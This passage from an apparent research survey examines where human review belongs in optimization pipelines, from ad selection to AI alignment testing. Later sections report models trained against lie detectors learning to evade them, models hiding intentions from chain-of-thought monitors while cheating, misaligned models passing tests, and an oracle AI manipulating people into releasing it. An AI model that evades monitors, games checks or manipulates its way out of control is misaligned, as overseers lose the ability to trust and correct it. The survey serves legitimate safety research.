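Whether 33.6 million is small depends on how rare the deceptive options are. If one option in a million were deceptive, there would be about 34 of them, so Armstrong must be assuming that they are much rarer. He also requires that none of the decisions involve switching on an AI that itself optimizes for passing inspection, because one such AI could produce a marketing world however few outcomes there were.

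### Advisers who need a yes

A proposer can also win approval by changing the person who gives it. An AI system designed to maximize the probability that it carries out the user's instructions can raise that probability by getting the user to ask for something easier. This problem is known as *user maximization*. In the shop, a program rewarded for every accepted draft might get more drafts accepted without improving the ads, either by attaching a persuasive argument to each draft or by sending so many poor ones that the staff lowered their standards.

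Even an adviser who mostly shares the chooser's goals may give distorted advice. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) studies an adviser who agrees with the chooser about which project is better but gets nothing if the chooser rejects them all. In its example, project one is worth either 1 or 7 and project two either 4 or 6, with equal chances, and only the adviser knows the values. Suppose the chooser can also reject both and keep something worth 5.2.

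Suppose the adviser always recommends the better project. A recommendation of project one then means that it's worth 7. A recommendation of project two means that it's worth 4 or 6, for an average of 5, so the chooser would reject it. Honest advice therefore breaks down. In the best equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing strategy alone, three things happen:

- When the projects are worth 1 and 4, the adviser recommends project one a third of the time, though both people would be better off with project two.
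- The chooser always accepts a recommendation of project one.
- The chooser accepts project two a quarter of the time. By holding back some of the weaker cases, the adviser has raised its average value when recommended from 5 to 5.2.

Che and colleagues call this pandering. The adviser favours the project that looks better when recommended, even though its average value can be lower. Here, project one averages 4 and project two averages 5.

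### When the objection applies

The shop's original human-last pipeline mostly avoids Armstrong's problem. Its hundred drafts come from a fixed pool, and the program ranks them by predicted clicks. Nobody has selected them for their effect on the staff, whose errors affect only the final choice from ten. If the drafts are about equally good, those errors matter slightly less than they would if the staff narrowed the hundred to ten, so putting the staff last slightly reduces the chance that a draft wins by fooling them.

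That protection weakens if clicks and staff approval have the same flaws. If an exaggerated headline appeals to both viewers and staff, selecting for clicks also selects for drafts that fool the staff. Whether the errors are independent matters as much here as in the two-lists model.

The protection could disappear if the shop trained the program to produce more drafts like those the staff had accepted, which would make it a proposer that adapts to their choices. Showing the staff only ten drafts would no longer limit the search, because most of it would happen before they saw anything. A later section covers experiments in which outputs optimized this way misled people.

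The wildfire game avoided this risk. Straitouri and colleagues trained their agent to play the game and used human play to decide how much choice to give people, but they judged each setting by the game's score. A pipeline in which people choose last can collect feedback with little of this risk if the feedback measures results rather than acceptance.

### The power to reject every option

A person who must choose from a bad list can only pick its best option. In the earlier six-draft example, a human-last pipeline with a shortlist of two gave the staff only E and F, neither worth more than 2, and they chose E. If they could reject any draft they scored below 5, they would turn down both and ask for the program's next two, D and C. They would then choose C, worth 5. Li and Zhu's system includes this step, generating new options whenever the person finds none satisfactory.

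Letting the chooser reject lists also limits strategic padding. In Barberà and Coelho's example, the proposer got candidate *a* appointed by listing only *a* and *d*. If the chooser could refuse any list that included neither of their favourites, *b* and *c*, the proposer would have to include one of them, and *b* would win.

But people reject options with the same judgement they use to choose, so a veto can't catch faults they don't see. Suppose each new list has a 10% chance of containing a good draft that the staff would accept and a 2% chance of containing a bad one that they would wrongly accept. If they keep asking for lists until they accept a draft, it will be bad about one time in six. Rejecting more lists doesn't change that proportion, and it may get worse if the proposer learns from each refusal. People would never veto a siren world, which is a bad outcome optimized to look good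 to them.

The veto also causes pandering. In Che and colleagues' example with an alternative worth 5.2, the chooser gets 5.75 on average. If she gave up the right to reject, the adviser would always pick the better project and she would get 6. If she keeps the veto, a better alternative can even hurt her, since her average result falls from 6 to 5.5 as the alternative's value rises from 5 to 5.5. Giving up the veto makes sense only when the adviser largely shares her ranking of the projects, which the shop can't assume of a program trained to get drafts accepted. Pandering would disappear if the chooser could see a project's true value after the adviser recommended it, but a shop choosing among untested ads can't.

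## The view that people should set the options and the machine should choose

If the shop's staff review the drafts first, no program has selected those drafts to appeal to them. The click predictor may still favour a bad draft that they let through, but it can't choose a misleading headline that they rejected, however many clicks it predicts. In the final steps of the Meta system that Lee and colleagues describe, people review the ads and a live test then chooses among them.

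Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, proves a simple result behind this view. Removing options from a set can't increase the largest amount by which the proxy overestimates any option in it, because every option that remains was there before. The result compares a set only with its own subsets, so a short list from a different source could still contain a larger overestimate than a long one.

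Restricting the options can also make a flawed proxy harmless. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) studies *unhackable* proxies, for which no switch between options raises the proxy score while lowering true value. In the earlier six-draft example, the click predictor is hackable, since switching from B to E raises the proxy score from 6 to 10 and cuts true value from 8 to 1. If the staff shortlist only A and B, no such switch exists, because both have a true value of 8.

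The only unhackable proxies on a sufficiently large set of possible behaviours are those that rank everything as true value does and those that score everything the same. A finite set nearly always has an unhackable proxy of neither kind, according to a corrected version of the theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026). But the shop's predictor may still be hackable. If the staff add C to their shortlist, the predictor picks it over B and the shop loses 3 points of true value.

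### How likely the program is to pick a bad option

Suppose each draft the staff approve has a probability $e$ of being bad, independently of the others. All $k$ approved drafts are good with probability $(1-e)^k$, and the program can pick a bad one only if the list contains one. So

$$P(\text{bad pick})\le 1-(1-e)^k$$

If $e$ is 1%, the risk is at most 9.6% with ten approved drafts and 63.4% with a hundred.

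These figures assume the worst possible proxy, a predictor that gives a bad draft the top score whenever the list contains one. If its scores were unrelated to whether a draft was bad, the risk would be 1% for a list of any length. Whether the staff's mistakes are independent matters less. Even if they are related, the risk can't exceed $ke$, which is 10% for ten drafts.

The error rate $e$ is the share of *approved* drafts that are bad, which differs from the share of bad drafts that the staff miss. If 10% of drafts are bad, and the staff approve 5% of the bad drafts and 50% of the good ones, $e$ is about 1.1%.

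The bound doesn't include the size of the original pool, but that size can affect $e$. If the staff apply a fixed bar, collecting more drafts of the same kind leaves $e$ unchanged. If they always shortlist their ten favourites, a larger pool gives them more chances to pick drafts they overrate, and $e$ can rise.

The pool must also stay fixed. If copywriters learn what the staff overlook, an error rate measured on last year's drafts is a poor guide to the error rate on this year's.

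### Quantilizers

The bound is weak for long lists because the program always takes the highest score. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a less extreme way of choosing in 2015. Her *quantilizer* needs a base distribution, meaning a source of options that people already trust, such as the actions a person would be likely to take. It then chooses in three steps:

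1. Rank the options by proxy score.
2. Keep the highest-ranked options that together make up a fraction $q$ of the base distribution's probability.
3. Pick one of them at random, in proportion to its base probability.

No option becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the base distribution. Let $D(a)$ be the base probability of option $a$, $Q(a)$ its probability under the quantilizer, and $c(a)\ge 0$ any cost that the proxy misses. Then

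$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,c(a)\;=\;\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[c]$$

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announces Taylor's work, states that choosing from the top 10% does at most ten times as much harm on average as choosing from the base distribution, and choosing from the top 1% at most a hundred times as much. Taylor also proved that no other method achieves a higher expected proxy score under the same limit. A method that picked any option more than $1/q$ times as often as the base distribution does could exceed the limit, because that option might carry all the hidden harm. The best method therefore picks the top-scoring options as often as the limit allows, as a quantilizer does.

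A small example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a rare option with a flaw that the proxy rewards:

| Option | Base probability | True value | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Sampling from the base gives an average true value of 0.743, while always picking the highest proxy score gives 0.4. A quantilizer with $q=0.5$ picks option 3 4% of the time and option 1 the rest, for an average of 0.88. With $q=0.1$, it picks option 3 20% of the time and averages 0.8. If a reviewer removed option 3 beforehand, the program could safely pick the highest proxy score and get 0.9.

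Quantilizers protect much less against common flaws. In one of Wahi's numerical examples, a worthless output makes up half of the base distribution and has the highest proxy score. A quantilizer with $q=0.5$ would pick it every time and get zero, while sampling from the base distribution averages 0.31.

This makes a human-approved pool a good base. People are more likely to notice common flaws than rare ones, and the quantilizer limits the damage from the rare flaws they miss. Suppose the staff approve a hundred drafts with a 1% error rate, and the program picks at random from the ten with the highest predicted click-through rates. The risk of running a bad ad is then at most 10%, whereas it could be as high as 63.4% if the program took the top draft.

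Taking the top draft from a list of ten has almost the same limit, 9.6%. But if proxy scores are normally distributed, a random pick from the top ten of a hundred has a higher average score, 1.73 standard deviations above the mean instead of 1.54. It also requires the shop's staff to approve ten times as many drafts.

### When quantilizing works

The experimental evidence is mixed. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, trained quantilizers on recordings of people playing three simulated games, each with a flawed proxy for the true score. In one game, a robot was supposed to hop forwards, but the proxy measured how far it leaned forwards, and an agent trained to maximize the proxy leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers got better true scores than the proxy-maximizing agents in all three games. However, a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation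 of the players only in the hopping game, and the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

A related method had modest success with robots controlled by models that take in images and instructions. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026), researchers drew 75 candidate actions and picked one at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely to be picked. Without selection, the robots completed 43.8% of tasks safely. The better settings raised that rate by eight or nine percentage points, but most of the gain disappeared when the method favoured high scores only slightly.

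Carey shows that quantilizing gives the best guarantee when true value can fall far below the proxy but can't exceed it by much. If possible losses are limited but gains aren't, either imitation or full optimization gives a better guarantee. If neither is limited, only imitation has any guarantee. *when to use quantilization*, a forum post on the same theory, adds that imitation is also better when proxy scores hardly differ, because departing from the base then risks hidden losses for little gain. For the shop, imitation would mean picking an approved draft at random.

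This approach also depends on having a trusted base distribution, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the question of where one would come from. One common answer is to train a model to imitate people, but Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that staying close to the imitator doesn't guarantee staying close to what people would do. In unfamiliar situations, a cautious imitator has to give some probability to actions that people would never take, because it hasn't seen enough to rule them out. An optimizer can then seek out those actions.

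Their proofs concern AI systems trained with a penalty for departing from the imitator, but quantilizers have a similar weakness. Suppose the staff would never write a fraudulent ad, but a model trained to imitate them writes one in every thousand drafts. A quantilizer with $q=0.01$ could then choose a fraudulent ad up to 10% of the time. Cohen and colleagues suggest using an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure. Restricting the program to a list of drafts the staff have actually approved also avoids this problem.

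### Delegation and why some good options are banned

Economists have studied the same arrangement with a person in the program's place. A *principal*, such as a chief executive, lets an *agent*, such as a manager, choose a project, knowing that the agent will pick whichever suits the agent best. The principal controls only the *delegation set*, the range of projects the agent may choose from. Bengt Holmström, who began this line of research in 1984, found that, under certain conditions, a principal should give more freedom to an agent whose preferences are closer to the principal's own. By the same logic, the shortlist should be longer when the click predictor is more accurate.

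Armstrong and Vickers (2010), in *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, consider a principal who can check the project that the agent chooses but doesn't know what else was available. Their working version (2008) starts with a regulator who wants mergers to bring the largest total gain to firms and consumers. If the regulator approved every merger with a positive total gain, a firm with two possible mergers would propose the more profitable one, even if the other was better overall. Banning mergers that hurt consumers can push the firm to the better merger, but it also blocks a worthwhile merger when that is the firm's only option.

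They give a simpler case in which an agent has two projects, each equally likely to be one of two types. The first type is worth 0.5 to the agent and 1 to the principal, and the second is worth 0.9 to the agent and 0.1 to the principal. If the principal allows both types, the agent takes the second whenever it is available, and the principal gets 0.325 on average. If the principal bans the second type, the average rises to 0.75. With the ban, the principal loses 0.1 in the quarter of cases where both projects are of the second type, but gains 0.9 in the half of cases where the agent has one of each.

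In the general model, the best delegation set has a bar that depends on how much the agent likes a project. Suppose the agent's payoff $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1, the principal's payoff $v$ is uniform between −1 and 1, and the number of available projects is random (a Poisson variable) with mean $\mu$. If the two payoffs are independent and the principal cares only about $v$, the principal should allow a project when

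$$v\ge\frac{\mu u}{4+\mu u}$$

If four projects are expected, a project worth nothing to the agent must be worth at least 0 to the principal, while one that gives the agent the maximum payoff must be worth at least 0.5. If fifty are expected, the 0.5 minimum rises to about 0.93.

The principal loses almost nothing by raising the bar slightly above zero, because the newly banned projects had almost no value to it. But the higher bar sometimes makes the agent switch to a project that the principal values much more. The effect is larger for the agent's favourite projects, since banning one of them leaves the agent more alternatives.

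For the shop, this means that the staff should be strictest with the drafts that the predictor scores highest. In the six-draft example, if they approve every draft worth at least 5 (A, B, C and D), the program runs D, worth 6. If they also ban C and D, even though both are good enough to run, it runs B, worth 8.

The staff have to stick to the ban, because an agent who expects the principal to relent when no permitted project turns up can hold back the permitted ones. Armstrong and Vickers show that when finding projects takes effort, the principal can benefit from allowing some projects it dislikes, so that the agent keeps looking. Human agents, such as copywriters, may therefore need looser rules than programs such as click predictors, which need no encouragement to search.

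### The proxy makes the final choice

Even when the staff filter the drafts first, range restriction means that the proxy, rather than the staff, largely determines which approved draft wins. If the worst approved draft scores highest on the proxy, the shop runs it.

The possible loss is limited, though, to the gap between the best and worst approved drafts. If every approved draft is worth at least 5, so is the winner. That protection depends on the staff's judgement. Given how poorly marketers predicted sales in Hartnett and colleagues' study, a shortlist based on expected sales might be little better than a random sample. The staff would do more good by removing misleading or offensive ads and letting the program predict clicks.

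The shop can also check whether the program chooses well. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) discusses an AI that picks the most promising research project from a list. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding both its choice and a random project from the list, then rewarding the AI according to how much better its choice turns out. The shop could likewise run both the program's pick and a random approved draft, then compare sales.

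### Safe pools and rich pools

A program can't choose an excellent draft that nobody put on the list. If one approved draft in a hundred is excellent, a list of ten has a 9.6% chance of containing at least one, and a list of a hundred has a 63.4% chance. The chances of including a bad draft are the same at a 1% error rate, so a longer list makes both kinds more likely to appear.

Better reviewing can improve this trade-off. To keep the risk of a bad pick below 10% with a hundred approved drafts and the worst possible proxy, the staff would have to cut their error rate from 1% to about 0.1%. Quantilizing, such as picking at random from the program's top ten drafts, also helps, but it will usually miss a single excellent draft even when the program ranks that draft first.

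Armstrong and O'Rourke consider an extreme case: a very capable AI that can only answer questions but would manipulate people into releasing it if it could. To prevent this, people draw up a list of permitted answers and the AI picks one. If the only permitted answers are yes and no, it can do almost nothing to manipulate anyone. But many questions need more possible answers, and nobody may know how long a message has to be before it becomes dangerous, so people may have to permit far fewer answers than they would like.

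### Pools too large to read

At \$2 a draft, reviewing ten thousand drafts would cost the shop \$20,000. The staff could instead approve parts rather than whole ads. Ten headlines, ten images and ten offers make a thousand possible ads, but the staff have only thirty items to check. Armstrong's search over 25 yes-or-no decisions also relies on a few choices combining into many possibilities.

The drawback is that parts that are fine separately can be bad together. A headline promising free delivery may be true for one offer and false for another. In a more worrying example from Armstrong and O'Rourke, people believe any five-bit message (32 possible answers) is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask two AIs for five bits each, but the AIs might collude on a pair of answers that is dangerous only in combination.

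MIRI reports that quantilizers can also behave poorly in repeated games. If the shop uses a quantilizer with $q=0.1$ for two campaigns in a row, a particular pair of ads can become a hundred times as likely as under the base distribution. If the harm comes only from running that pair, the tenfold limit no longer applies.

The staff could also read a random sample instead of approving every draft, because a quantilizer only needs a base that is safe on average. If they read 300 randomly chosen drafts and find no bad ones, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the drafts from that source are bad. Quantilizing over the source with $q=0.1$ would then keep the risk of choosing a bad draft below 10%, and the reading would cost \$600. This works only if the staff can recognize a bad draft and the source hasn't adapted to them. It also helps little if a single bad ad could ruin the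 shop, since even a very small chance of that might be too high.

### Written rules

The shop could instead write a rule, such as "no unproven health claims", and let the program choose any draft that complies. This works for any number of drafts, but the program may choose one that nobody has read. A program that writes its own drafts could find that "doctors can't stop talking about it" attracts clicks without breaking the rule.

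Written objectives have often failed in this way. Carey lists several cases. In one, researchers rewarded simulated creatures for walking fast, and the creatures grew long legs and fell over, which counted as speed. Restricting the options also loses most of its benefit when the rule still allows a very large set, because the unhackability results are much less favourable for large sets than for finite lists.

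The delegation model largely avoids this difficulty by assuming that the principal can check what the chosen project is really worth. A rule about wording doesn't check what a draft is worth. The shop can partly make up for this by having someone read the winning draft before it runs, which would cost \$2.

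## The view that a human check should stay outside the optimization

On this view, a check's place in the sequence matters less than whether the source of candidates adapts to it. Suppose the shop's staff read the winning draft at the very end of the pipeline, just before it runs. If they throw out a draft they reject and look at another, their judgement is a held-out check. But if a copywriter or a program reworks the draft until they accept it, the drafts start to adapt to the staff, and their approval becomes weaker evidence that an ad is good.

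### MacDermott's example

MacDermott's 2025 post argues for this view with an example about AI alignment, meaning whether a model has the goals its developers intended. The developers have a long list of training ideas, 10% of which produce an aligned model. They also have a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. The test is easy to circumvent, because a tiny change to the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) would allow any misaligned model that fails to pass while remaining misaligned.

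Suppose the developers save the test for the end of training, discard any model that fails and start again with another idea. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are aligned and 90 of those pass. Another 90 of the 900 misaligned models also pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. In odds form, with $A$ for aligned and $T$ for passing the test,

$$\frac{P(A\mid T)}{P(\neg A\mid T)}=\frac{P(T\mid A)}{P(T\mid \neg A)}\cdot\frac{P(A)}{P(\neg A)}=\frac{0.9}{0.1}\cdot\frac{0.1}{0.9}=1$$

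Now suppose they penalize failure during training. Training moves the weights in small steps towards a lower penalty, and for a misaligned model, the smallest change that avoids the penalty is one that lets it pass while still misaligned. Nearly all models then pass, and about 10% of them are aligned. The 50% follows from the assumptions, while the 10% is MacDermott's guess about how training would go. Both cases use the same final test at the same point.

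MacDermott accepts that a held-out test can still be too weak. If only 1% of ideas work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, the odds after a pass are 2 to 99, or about a 2% chance of alignment. Several tests could help if their errors are independent, because their likelihood ratios multiply. Seven such tests would raise the chance to 56%, but if they all missed the same problems, they would do little better than one.

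### What if the ideas succeed or fail together?

A commenter on the post objected that training ideas probably don't succeed or fail independently of each other, because alignment may turn out to be easy, so that many ideas work, or hard, so that almost none do.

In an extreme case, suppose there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. If the first model passes, it still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But if the first model fails and the second passes, the two results cancel and the chance is back to 10%. After two failures and a pass, it is about 1%. Developers who keep trying until a model passes will always end up with a passing model, but it will be aligned only 10% of the time, the same as if they had trained against the test.

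MacDermott agreed that rejecting and retrying helps only when some ideas work and others don't, but doubted that every idea would work even if alignment were easy. So developers should count their failures, because a pass on the twentieth attempt is usually less reassuring than a pass on the first.

### When training on the check is better

According to a published reply to MacDermott, the odds formula applies to any training method, including one that uses the test. Training on the test tends to lower the likelihood ratio, because more misaligned models pass, but it may also raise the prior odds that a model is aligned. The product of the two gives the odds that a model that passes is aligned. In MacDermott's example the likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 1, so training on the test would have to raise the share of aligned models from 10% to 50% to break even.

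That could happen if a model's values form early and then persist. A weak model may be unable to fake good behaviour, so rewarding it for passing could shape its values before it learns to deceive. The reply also disputes how much follows from passing and failing models lying close together, because a small reward for passing will change little if the rest of the training objective strongly favours models that fail.

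Discarding models that fail the test can also be expensive. Only 18% of models pass in the example, so the developers need between five and six training runs on average. At the reply's hypothetical price of \$10 billion per run, that would cost about \$56 billion. A developer who can afford only one run can't discard a model that fails, and may do better to use the test to improve that run.

Experiments support parts of both positions. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes work by FAR, an AI safety research group, that trained language models against a lie detector. With one training method and a detector that caught fewer than about 70% of lies, the models learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. With a detector that caught more than about 80%, or a strong enough penalty for moving away from an honest starting model, they lied less than 25% of the time. OpenAI's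 *CoT Monitoring* covers training against a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Light training pressure made models more capable and better aligned. Under heavy pressure, they learned to hide their intentions while still cheating at a significant rate.

The survey concludes that developers should probably train on some checks and hold others back. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* similarly argues that any measure may be a reasonable training target, provided that measures uncorrelated with it remain for validation. Two checks can be correlated because they miss the same faults, or because training on one makes the other less reliable. Comparing their results on ordinary models might reveal the first problem but not the second.

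Another reason to apply preferences after training is unrelated to gaming. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* shows that, under certain conditions, training a predictor with some errors weighted more heavily makes it less informative. Suppose the shop predicts which ads will draw complaints, and running an ad that draws them is four times as bad as dropping a harmless one. It should drop any ad with at least a 20% risk. If two drafts have risks of 10% and 40%, it runs the first and drops the second. If weighted training has blurred both predictions to 25%, it drops both, and its expected loss rises from 1.0 to 1.5. No later threshold can separate the two drafts. The conclusion can reverse when people find detailed probabilities hard to use, because building the preference into the predictor saves them that work.

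### The dispute over filtering and training on human approval

A similar argument took place in December 2022 over reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. The alternative is to leave the model unchanged and filter its outputs. Buck (2022), in *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”*, wrote that RLHF didn't seem worse than other ways of making a model helpful. A researcher who posts as davidad disagreed in the comments.

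He starts from the fact that raters make predictable mistakes, such as preferring an impressive fabrication to "I don't know". In ordinary writing, text that looks well reasoned is also more likely to be coherent, and a model trained to predict text picks up this correlation. RLHF rewards text for looking well reasoned, so it can break the correlation. A filter picks from outputs in which the correlation still holds, so the outputs that pass are more likely to have the quality the raters were looking for.

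Buck doubted that this holds if the training includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ). If $\pi_0(y)$ is the original probability of output $y$, $r(y)$ its rating and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of training is

$$\pi(y)\propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Two outputs with the same rating therefore keep the same relative probability. If 70% of the outputs at some rating were true before training, 70% are true afterwards. A filter that uses only ratings has the same property, so in this ideal case RLHF breaks the correlation no more than filtering does. Buck added that he would prefer an argument that didn't rely on the penalty.

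Another commenter, working with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, offered a toy model in which training does worse. A language model mixes three modules. Module A aims for text that is true and persuasive, B for text that is true only, and C for text that is persuasive only. With weights $w$ that add up to one, an output's truth and persuasiveness are

$$T=w_A a+w_B b,\qquad P=w_A a+w_C c$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ vary randomly around each module's average. Raters see only $P$. Suppose the weights start equal, the averages are 1, 1 and 2, and each module has a standard deviation of one. The average output then has a truth score of 0.67 and a persuasiveness of 1. Training for persuasiveness puts all the weight on C, which raises persuasiveness to 2 and cuts truth to zero. An output from the original model that happens to reach a persuasiveness of 2 has an expected truth score of 1.17, because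 high persuasiveness is partly due to module A.

Filtering, however, requires many outputs for each one accepted. Only about one output in 59 reaches 2. If C's average were 4, matching the trained model's persuasiveness would take about 2.7 million outputs per acceptance.

Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, replied that the result arises because the model requires the weights to add up to one, which prevents training from producing the mixture of outputs that filtering finds. He argued that, with a KL penalty, the two methods can differ only because of a limit of this kind. The commenter who proposed the model also doubted that it explained the failures seen in practice, since it predicts no harm from best-of-n and experiments had found some.

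A different example, from the commenter LawrenceC, favours filtering even if training works perfectly. It has a million ordinary sentences, with ratings spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one adversarial sentence rated 100,000. A filter that accepts anything above 99 passes about 10,000 ordinary sentences, so the adversarial one makes up about one in 10,000 acceptances. For RLHF to keep it below 1% of outputs, the penalty would have to be so strong that a sentence rated 100 was less than 1% more likely than one rated 0, and training would achieve almost nothing. But the advantage depends on the filter using a threshold. Best-of-n would return the adversarial sentence whenever it was drawn, and capping ratings at 100 would solve most of the problem for RLHF.

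Erik Jenner, also in the comments, thought filtering and training should be compared at the same rating, since strong filtering can break correlations too. He still saw a way training could do worse. Suppose appearance and quality correlate at 0.5. The best-looking of 1,000 outputs would be about 3.2 standard deviations above average in appearance and 1.6 in quality. Training could reach the same appearance without improving quality at all. Jenner said he was unsure what kinds of change RLHF makes.

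That remains the main point in dispute. The formula describes where training would end if it worked perfectly, but real training may stop elsewhere. Buck cited Gao and colleagues' finding that true scores track proxy scores in a similar way under best-of-n and reinforcement learning (discussed in the next section). Davidad thought this evidence left out the gap that worried him most, between a rater's quick click and what a research team would conclude with unlimited time. An experiment that treats one automated score as the truth can't measure that gap.

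### Passing one test and then the next

So far, each candidate has stayed the same from one stage to the next. In *Sequential Strategic Screening*, Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2023) study applicants who can change between tests. Once applicants pass a test, they no longer have to meet its requirements and can prepare for the next one. They know every test, and changing their features takes effort but doesn't make them better qualified.

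The applicant can be represented as a point on a map, where the distance moved is the effort a change takes. Applicants pass the first test if they are on or north of a line that starts a quarter of a mile north of this point and runs three miles north for every four miles east. They pass the second test if they are at least a mile east of the starting point. The region that satisfies both tests is a wedge with its corner one mile east and one mile north of the start.

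An applicant who has to pass both tests at once walks 1.41 miles straight to the corner. If the tests come one after the other, the applicant can walk a quarter of a mile north, pass the first, then walk a mile east and pass the second. This route, which Cohen and colleagues call a zig-zag, is 1.25 miles long and ends at a point that would fail the first test.

The order now matters, even though both tests are threshold filters. If the eastern test comes first, this applicant's best option, by their formula, is to walk to the corner. Someone willing to walk 1.3 miles would pass in one order and fail in the other. Neither order is safer in general, because the result reverses for an applicant in the mirror-image position.

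There is no limit to how much zig-zagging can shorten the route. Suppose the wedge is very narrow and its corner is 300 miles east. An applicant at the start might pass the first test by walking one mile north and the second by walking two miles back south, covering three miles instead of at least 300. Zig-zagging doesn't shorten the route when the wedge is a right angle or wider, or when the applicant initially fails every test and higher values on any feature never hurt on any test.

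The shop could face the same problem if copywriters are allowed to edit drafts between stages. A copywriter could get a sober draft past the staff and then add an exaggerated headline to raise its predicted clicks. The shop can prevent this by freezing drafts after the first stage or by applying both checks to the final version. Nobody edits drafts between stages in the shop's original pipeline, so zig-zagging is impossible there.

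Joint testing is harder to exploit when the pass marks are the same, but Cohen and colleagues find that stricter tests in sequence can do better. Suppose applicants can change their features by only a fixed total distance, and the employer shifts each pass line by that distance. Unqualified applicants start on the wrong side of at least one original line, so they can't reach the new one. Some qualified applicants now have to change their features too, which is easier when the tests are separate. Both stricter joint tests and stricter sequential tests therefore keep out all unqualified applicants, but the sequential tests admit at least as many qualified ones. The result requires straight pass lines and a known limit on how far people can move, which few employers would have.

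### Selection, adaptation and co-adaptation

"Outside the optimization" can mean several things, and Wahi separates three processes that a check may be part of. In the first, a fixed generator produces candidates and a fixed procedure selects those with high scores. In the second, someone repeatedly revises the generator against a fixed scorer. In the third, which Wahi calls *co-adaptation*, the scorer changes as well. For example, the shop might notice that its click predictor overrates exaggerated headlines and retrain it. Copywriters would then look for whatever the new version overrates.

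Wahi's earlier work on a production system gives an example of the second process. An automated judge scored a language model's explanations. A revision to the model's standing instructions raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the model's precision at identifying defects didn't improve.

The first process can do damage too, even though nothing adapts. Wahi illustrates this with a generator that has five possible outputs and two alternative proxies:

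| Output | Base probability | True value | First proxy | Second proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

A random output has an average true value of 0.31. Under the first proxy, best-of-n with eight draws raises this to 0.68 because output 3 becomes more likely. With 100 draws the average falls to 0.29, and with thousands it approaches 0.10 because output 5 is nearly always selected. A mathematical stand-in for training raises the average to about 0.67 before it falls to 0.40 at the strongest setting. Under the second proxy, where the quantilizer in the previous section also failed, both methods lower the average true value from the start.

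These are exact calculations on invented numbers, and Wahi reports no new experiments with language models. They still show that a fixed generator isn't enough. MacDermott's argument also relies on the check being a threshold filter. If the first proxy only had to reach 0.8, the accepted outputs would average 0.79, however many the generator produced. A threshold of 0.9 would leave only outputs 4 and 5, with an average of 0.36. Keeping a check out of training preserves its accuracy, even when that accuracy is very low. Under the second proxy, a threshold of 0.8 gives an average of 0.22, which is worse than having no check.

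### How rejections turn into training

MacDermott notes that developers usually use earlier validation scores to decide which training ideas to try next, rather than picking ideas at random until one passes. They also usually want the highest score they can get. The check then begins to influence what they produce, although MacDermott says overfitting is a much smaller problem in practice than with direct training.

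How quickly a check wears out depends on what people do with a failure. Return to the example in which 10% of models are aligned. Suppose that instead of discarding a failed model, the developers adjust it slightly and test it again. Assume that each adjustment gives a fresh test result but leaves the model as aligned or misaligned as before. If they give up on an idea after a set number of tests, the models that pass are aligned this often:

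| Tests allowed per idea | Share of passing models that are aligned |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 5 | 21% |
| 10 | 15% |
| 20 | 11% |

Nobody has trained on the test here, and the developers learn only whether each model passed. Yet after 20 attempts the result is almost what MacDermott expects from training against the test directly. Adjusting a failed model gives it another chance of passing but, unlike starting again with a new idea, no new chance of alignment. A copywriter at the shop would be doing the same thing by changing a few words after each refusal and resubmitting.

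Copywriters learn to get past the check faster when the shop explains its rejections. A copywriter who is told "the discount looks misleading" knows what to disguise, and would learn much less from a bare refusal. The shop may still want to give explanations, because honest copywriters need to know what to fix, but it then needs a different check for the revised draft.

Moving the human check further from the optimizer slows optimization for human approval but doesn't stop it. In the 2022 dispute, davidad suggested training AI systems to achieve formally specified goals in a simulation. People would inspect the results and rewrite the goals if they disliked what they saw, so the system would never be trained on their approval. Robert Kirk, another commenter, replied that repeatedly revising the goals until the results look good still creates some pressure towards looking good, though less.

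Leaks can also be accidental. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that developers can easily put training pressure on behaviour they meant to hold out, and then draw badly wrong conclusions from their evaluations. But Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes a case where graders accidentally saw models' chains of thought during training, and a measure of how useful those chains were for monitoring stayed fairly constant. The developers reran the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and again found no effect on this measure. The review considers these results moderately strong evidence that the accident did little harm to monitoring.

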